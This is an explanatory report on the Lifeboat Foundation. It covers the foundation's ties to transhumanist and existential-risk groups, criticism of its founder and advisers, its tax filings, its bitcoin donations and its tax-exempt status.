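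Cannon suspected that the new directors of Humanity+ wanted to drop a religious affiliate and closed the whole program to avoid looking anti-religious. He cited two awkward exchanges, one about acknowledging a Mormon contribution to a project and one about money. His theory looks weaker because Humanity+ took the Mormon group back that October. Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Affiliation Renewed with Humanity+* (2010) attributes the break to Humanity+ reassessing its goals and criteria. Lifeboat played no part in the break in either account.

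The revived program included the Singularity Institute and Foresight. By 2017 its affiliates also included IEET, Alcor, the SENS Research Foundation, which works on aging, and a Christian transhumanist group, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ adds CTA to short list of affiliates* (2017). Both later announcements give only examples, so Lifeboat could have joined after 2010 without being named. Still, three related organizations formally affiliated with Humanity+, and Lifeboat is not known to have done so, even though both founders of the WTA are on Lifeboat's board list.

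Lifeboat worked with Humanity+ without an affiliation. On April 18, 2010, twelve days after the program ended, Lifeboat announced that it and the website Singularity Hub would be media sponsors of the Humanity+ summit at Harvard that June. Media sponsors usually give publicity in return for a mention, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil to keynote "H+ Summit @ Harvard"* (2010) does not say that Lifeboat paid anything, though it credits the arrangement to "our growing resources" and asks readers to suggest more events to sponsor. Lifeboat is the only source for this sponsorship, which was not the case for the 2008 seminar.

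### A merger and two alliances

The journalist William Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro founded the Alliance to Rescue Civilization to keep a "backup" of human knowledge and culture off the Earth, perhaps on the Moon, so that survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. By February 2, 2007, the Alliance was "now a part of the Lifeboat Foundation", according to *Darwin and Luna* (2007) on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration. That day, Burrows argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that the survival of humanity was the main reason to settle the Moon.

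A merger is a deeper commitment than a shared seminar, because one organization gives up its independence. The merger with the Alliance also made sense for Lifeboat, which began with a plan for space arks and still wanted a refuge off the planet. But it is unclear whether the Alliance brought any money, staff or members. Its founders were space advocates, so the merger is no evidence that Lifeboat was close to the WTA or the Singularity Institute.

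In 2015 the Lifeboat Foundation joined the Alliance for Space Development, a coalition formed by the National Space Society and the Space Frontier Foundation. Other members included the Mars Society and Tea Party in Space. NASA Watch's *Alliance for Space Development Revealed (Yawn)* (2015) commented, "Truly an alliance of the giants." Lifeboat's *World's first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars* (2013) also called the foundation a partner of the Bitcoin Foundation and *Bitcoin Magazine*, but didn't say what the partners would do. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the magazine, was on one of Lifeboat's boards.

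### World Futures Day and the question of grants

In recent years, Lifeboat's most regular contact with Humanity+ has been through World Futures Day, a 24-hour public conversation that The Millennium Project, a futures think tank, hosts on Zoom every March 1. Humanity+ was already a partner in 2022, but The Millennium Project's *Join a 24-Hour Round-the-World Conversation to Celebrate World Futures Day* did not mention Lifeboat that year. Lifeboat Foundation's *World Futures Day will take place on March 1st* (2023) lists both organizations, and The Millennium Project has named both every year since.

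Nearly 500 people attended World Futures Day in 2025. In *Thank You for Making World Futures Day 2025 a Success!* (2025), the host, The Millennium Project, credited five partner organizations with taking part "through representatives and members". Its *World Futures Day 2026* (2026) lists Lifeboat and Humanity+ among the supporters again. This is good evidence that Lifeboat is still active and accepted among futurists, but weaker evidence of a bond with Humanity+, because each could have dealt only with the host. Lifeboat's 2023 release listed thirty participants as "our" people, repeating a practice from 2008. One of the thirty was Jerome Glenn, who leads The Millennium Project.

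Lifeboat uses the word "support" loosely. In its review of 2025, it wrote that it had "supported countless conferences this year". For most of them, the only support it described was a talk by one of its advisers, as at a London workshop on blood cancers. It listed TransVision Madrid, a transhumanist conference, because its advisers included ten speakers and five members of the scientific committee, among them Sandberg and Vita-More. It offered its members free tickets to a few events. By this standard, Lifeboat could also have claimed to support Convergence 08. The 2008 seminar is stronger evidence than almost anything in the review because Lifeboat set out to raise a specific sum for it and IEET acknowledged the help.

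No joint grant between Lifeboat and any of the six neighboring organizations has come to light, although a small one could have gone unannounced. The grants Lifeboat publicized went to other recipients. The money it earmarked in 2008 for Freitas's NanoShield study was to support him individually, not the WTA or Foresight, where he also had roles. Later it paid for Teachers in Space, an education group, to fly three classroom experiments on a high-altitude glider in Nevada, and it gave seed money to *Goodnight Moon Base*, a children's bedtime book.

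## What people in these circles wrote, and what the accounts show

No official assessment of Lifeboat by the WTA, Foresight, the Singularity Institute or FHI is known. They may have kept their opinions private or seen no reason to form one. In March 2016, Humanity+'s *H+ Magazine* published a review of Lifeboat's anthology *Visions of the Future*, but the reviewer, Harry Bentham, was a Lifeboat adviser, and a book review isn't an assessment of the publisher.

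The known judgments therefore come from individuals. Many of them wrote under pseudonyms on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded, so their employers are unknown. Many supporters of the Singularity Institute used the forum, but nobody who commented there spoke for the institute.

### Favorable mentions

The Existential Risk Reduction Career Network, a group for people who wanted to donate a large part of their income, listed the Singularity Institute, FHI and Lifeboat on its front page as examples of nonprofits working to reduce existential risk. A commenter on the network's LessWrong announcement complained that people kept putting Lifeboat on such lists although it didn't appear to do anything useful. Someone who evidently ran the front page called this "a good point", promised to update the page, and added that they didn't know of anyone who suggested donating to Lifeboat.

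Another commenter defended Lifeboat mildly, suggesting that it was trying to raise the prestige of work on existential risk. This commenter recalled that some people they respected were on its boards, but was unsure what to conclude. The critic replied that some of the things Lifeboat associated itself with were ridiculous. In the critic's account, Lifeboat loses nothing by inviting an adviser, nor does the adviser by accepting, but each respected name attracts donations and more names. If that is right, the boards could grow to 3,000 people without many of them thinking highly of Lifeboat.

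In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (February 2014), the grantmaker Open Philanthropy listed Lifeboat among seven organizations that worked on such risks in general. The listing was not an endorsement. Open Philanthropy called its investigation "rather cursory" and said it did not have a strong understanding of the track record of organizations in the field. It had relied mainly on conversations with Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who named Lifeboat, and Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, who did not.

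Shulman's omission of Lifeboat is weak evidence of what he thought of it, and even weaker evidence of what FHI thought. He was describing the community that identifies itself with existential risk, while Baum was listing organizations that worked across many catastrophic risks. Baum left out MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, which was one of the two largest organizations on Open Philanthropy's list. Naming Lifeboat also did not commit Baum to its plans. In the same conversation, he said the general consensus was that grain stores or bunkers on Earth would probably be more cost-effective than putting more people in space, at least for some decades. That counts against Lifeboat's original idea, the space ark.

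A donation would be a clearer sign of approval than a place on a list. The cryptocurrency news site Protos reports in *Lifeboat Foundation's donations are a blast from crypto past* that Lifeboat's listed donors include Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Cambridge risk center CSER. Protos does not say how much he gave. The donor list may also contain mistakes. It credited the software developer J. R. Willett with a gift of less than $5, but Willett told Protos he had never donated.

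### Refusals and doubts

At least two people turned down seats on the scientific advisory board, for very different reasons. One was the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objected in 2005 to Lifeboat's ideas. In the discussion under his published refusal, he added that a working ark was improbable. He pointed to the failure of Biosphere 2, a sealed artificial habitat in Arizona, and to the lack of interest in settling Antarctica permanently, which would be far easier than settling space. One reader asked whether the invitation was a prank. Another thought planning for the Singularity might make sense, but recommended Yudkowsky's papers rather than Lifeboat's as careful work on the subject.

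Patri Friedman said he declined an invitation from Lifeboat because Klien had a bad reputation. He wrote this in a comment on an August 2007 Econlib blog post that quoted Lifeboat's list of the top ten transhumanist technologies. Friedman was working on floating cities, and he said Lifeboat had invited him because of that work. The same interest had led Klien to start the Atlantis Project. Friedman was relying on another person's account of Klien, which he believed, so his comment is good evidence of why he refused, but it can't show whether Klien deserved the reputation.

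People who accepted seats could be unimpressed too. Sonia Arrison, the Lifeboat adviser who also appears among Foresight's board members, told the journalist Ashlee Vance that Lifeboat was "basically a Website, that raises money for various things". Vance quoted the remark in *The New York Times* in July 2010. Arrison was speaking for herself, not for Foresight, and may not have meant it as criticism. But she was describing an organization she advised, and she did not call it a think tank or a research organization.

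### The 2007 essay and the 2011 attack

Klien's guest essay appeared on Pamela Geller's blog on August 13, 2007, eight days before Friedman's comment. He claimed that no civilization had yet survived the "Religion of Science". He supported this with the Doomsday argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to estimate how many people are likely ever to live. He concluded that Earth must have the most technologically advanced civilization that humanity could know about. Any that had advanced further had presumably not lasted. He called for self-sustaining colonies in space and elsewhere.

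Readers of Bostrom would have recognized much of this, because he also took seriously the possibility that advanced technology destroys the civilizations that develop it. Klien's choice of host caused the trouble, along with the passage in which he called Lifeboat's mission statement a Trojan Horse.

In 2011 Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who taught mathematics and physics at Wells College in New York State, attacked Lifeboat over both. He had some standing among transhumanists, having written for IEET and *H+ Magazine*. Readers on LessWrong summarized his article as an exposé of how Klien used Lifeboat to further a neoconservative agenda. Loosemore also called Lifeboat "spectacularly ineffectual". As far as he could see, it had a discussion list where a few people occasionally argued and boards where nothing happened. He thought it was effective only at raising money and giving its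 founder a high profile.

Loosemore relied on the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights organization that tracks extremist groups, for his case against Geller. Its *Geller Promises to ‘Save’ Non-Muslims in Muslim Countries* (2011) described her as co-head of Stop Islamization of America, which the center classed as an anti-Muslim hate group. Some LessWrong readers rejected the center as too political to be a neutral judge. Their objection applies more to the hate-group label than to the facts that Klien wrote for Geller's blog and Lifeboat made Geller a member.

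The readers who considered more than the label still disagreed about what the article proved. One complained that it was misleading to treat Klien and Lifeboat as the same thing. Another answered that Klien was Lifeboat's founder and president, and that Loosemore had criticized the organization separately. A third found Geller's views disgusting but saw no real anti-science agenda in Klien's essay. A fourth was not very worried about secret motives and wanted to know whether Lifeboat was effective at reducing existential risk.

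They also argued over whether Klien had written the Trojan Horse passage. Loosemore had linked to a cached copy, which at least one reader at first thought came from Klien's blog. A skeptic pointed to a version of the essay on Geller's blog that discussed the "Religion of Science" without mentioning a Trojan Horse, and the readers wondered whether Geller had changed the text. One said a person would have to be "nuts" to label their own Trojan horse, and the readers found it odd that Klien would leave such an incriminating statement online for years.

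Klien probably wrote the passage. An archived copy of the essay dates from January 27, 2008, about three years before the quarrel. A later account cites this copy and quotes the passage as part of the essay's conclusion, so it is unlikely that anyone invented it to embarrass him in 2011. The passage also fits the rest of the essay. Geller could have edited the essay before publishing it in 2007, but there is no sign that Klien disowned any part of it.

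Neither Klien nor Michael Anissimov, Lifeboat's former fundraiser, is known to have replied publicly to Loosemore. It is unclear whether Anissimov knew about the essay while he was at Lifeboat, or what he thought of it.

Loosemore also attacked the Singularity Institute, and was not acting on its behalf. He had argued since 2005 that the institute pictured future AI too narrowly, as a machine driven by a fixed mathematical measure of its goals, and that such a design would probably never reach human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky banned him from a mailing list in 2006. In 2012 Loosemore called the institute's supporters "cult-like" and accused them of suppressing dissent. Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the institute, replied that readers had merely voted down Loosemore's comments, and called his account "misleading to the point of being dishonest". Others who remembered the ban thought Yudkowsky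 had treated Loosemore unfairly.

This history may explain some of Loosemore's tone, but it has little bearing on whether he was right about Lifeboat. He was hostile to both organizations, so his attack on Lifeboat can't be taken as the institute's opinion.

Harry Bentham's account is more useful for understanding how advisers reacted, because he had no quarrel with Lifeboat when he learned of the controversy. In an undated Beliefnet post, he wrote that Lifeboat "hasn't actually produced any useful research" and that some of its warnings resembled neoconservative fiction. He didn't mind ideas that sounded like science fiction, but he protested strongly against Geller's membership and thought that Klien might have to remove her to protect Lifeboat's credibility. He wrote that people who believed in a clash between the West and Islam were "no futurists".

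Yet Bentham did not resign. He had made some useful contacts through Lifeboat, and he compared his disagreement with it to his smaller political differences with IEET and Humanity+, which he didn't plan to leave either. So for a time Lifeboat's list of futurists included someone who thought the organization had little value. Other advisers may have felt the same without writing about it.

### What the tax filings show

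Loosemore, Bentham and the LessWrong critics all accused Lifeboat of doing very little. American charities must report their income and spending to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and a LessWrong commenter who disliked Lifeboat spent about an hour reading its filings for 2007 to 2009, then looked at those for 2010 and 2011. The earlier filings showed budgets of around $50,000 a year. The commenter noticed nothing obviously wrong with them, barring padded publishing costs or false figures, though Lifeboat had not explained what it was publishing.

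The later filings are more informative:

| | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $36,000 (donations) | $50,200 (all revenue) |
| Fees to independent contractors | $25,000 | $32,500 |
| Klien's reported pay | None | $29,800 |

In 2010 Lifeboat also spent $6,500 on rent and about $100 on printing. It reported $4,000 of website design and $600 of educational videos among its accomplishments. Klien said he worked 60 hours a week for no pay, so the commenter wondered who the contractors were. The 2011 filing suggested that most of the contractor money went to Klien himself. This is a reasonable guess about 2010, but Lifeboat did not name its contractors that year.

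Klien's pay in 2011 was 59% of Lifeboat's revenue, so donors who thought they were funding defenses against nanoweapons were mostly paying for his time. But he does not seem to have been getting rich from the charity, since he earned less than $10 an hour if he was still working 60 hours a week.

The complaints about Lifeboat's results also need to be weighed against the small revenue reported in its filings. FHI and MIRI each had a budget of about $1.1 million when Open Philanthropy looked at the field, roughly 22 times Lifeboat's revenue in 2011. FHI had the equivalent of twelve full-time employees. Nobody could reasonably expect comparable research from Lifeboat, although its long list of programs encouraged the comparison.

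Vance reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in December 2011 that Lifeboat had raised more than $500,000 in all, and that most of it had gone to "supporting conferences and publishing papers". That total is plausible for a nine-year-old organization that took in about $50,000 a year. The description of the spending is harder to reconcile with the 2010 filing, unless it includes Klien's own work on conferences and papers. Vance also found it "unclear how far along" the shields and other programs were.

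Lifeboat took part in the 2008 seminar with IEET and CRN, and it has continued to publish. In its review of 2025 it reported a third edition of *Visions of the Future*, whose previous edition ran to 730 pages, and new or updated reports, including one by Martin Rees on interstellar travel. It also said it had "written nearly 150,000 educational blog posts". The blog was running by January 2007, so that is more than twenty posts a day, and most of them are probably short pointers to other people's news. The review covers books, the website, a Facebook page and conferences in detail, but it reports no progress on a shield or an ark. The critics were right about the programs Lifeboat was best known for, although they were wrong if they meant that it did nothing.

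### Bitcoin and tax-exempt status

Lifeboat's finances changed in 2013, when it began collecting bitcoin. By April it had about $72,000 in bitcoin donations and pledges. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *World's first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars* (2013), by November 22 a pledge of 500 bitcoins from the internet entrepreneur Brian Cartmell had taken the fund to $500,000, about ten times Lifeboat's 2011 revenue. Cartmell also promised to match the next 500 bitcoins from others.

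Protos later examined Lifeboat's cryptocurrency addresses and found that they had received more than 1,100 bitcoins and about 190 ether. These totals may overstate the donations. The ether, for instance, came from an exchange's address, so it could have been a gift or Lifeboat moving its own holdings.

It is unclear what became of the money. Protos' *Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go* reported that the listed addresses held almost nothing, while the site's other article said Lifeboat still had significant holdings. Both could be true if Lifeboat moved coins to addresses it doesn't publish. It did send some to exchanges, where it could have sold or stored them. The nearly empty addresses therefore don't prove that anyone misused the donations, but Lifeboat has not published an account that would settle the question.

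At the end of 2025 Lifeboat held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $25,000. One bitcoin was then worth more than three times that, so either Lifeboat had little of its bitcoin left or it was unwilling to spend it on running costs.

Protos found that Lifeboat had last filed paperwork with the IRS in 2016 and had been on the agency's automatic revocation list since 2020. The IRS automatically revokes a charity's tax exemption after three years without a filing, so revocation is not a finding of fraud. Lifeboat kept telling donors that their gifts were tax-deductible, and it did not answer when Protos asked about its tax status.

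The foundation has probably regained its tax exemption since the revocation. Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, an entry in an online directory of nonprofits, lists it as a tax-exempt charity with an IRS ruling dated August 2024 and says donors can deduct their gifts. The IRS keeps charities on its revocation list after reinstating them, so the foundation's presence there is compatible with this. Both Protos articles are undated and may describe the period before the ruling. Donations made between the revocation and August 2024 may not have been deductible, depending on whether the IRS backdated its decision.
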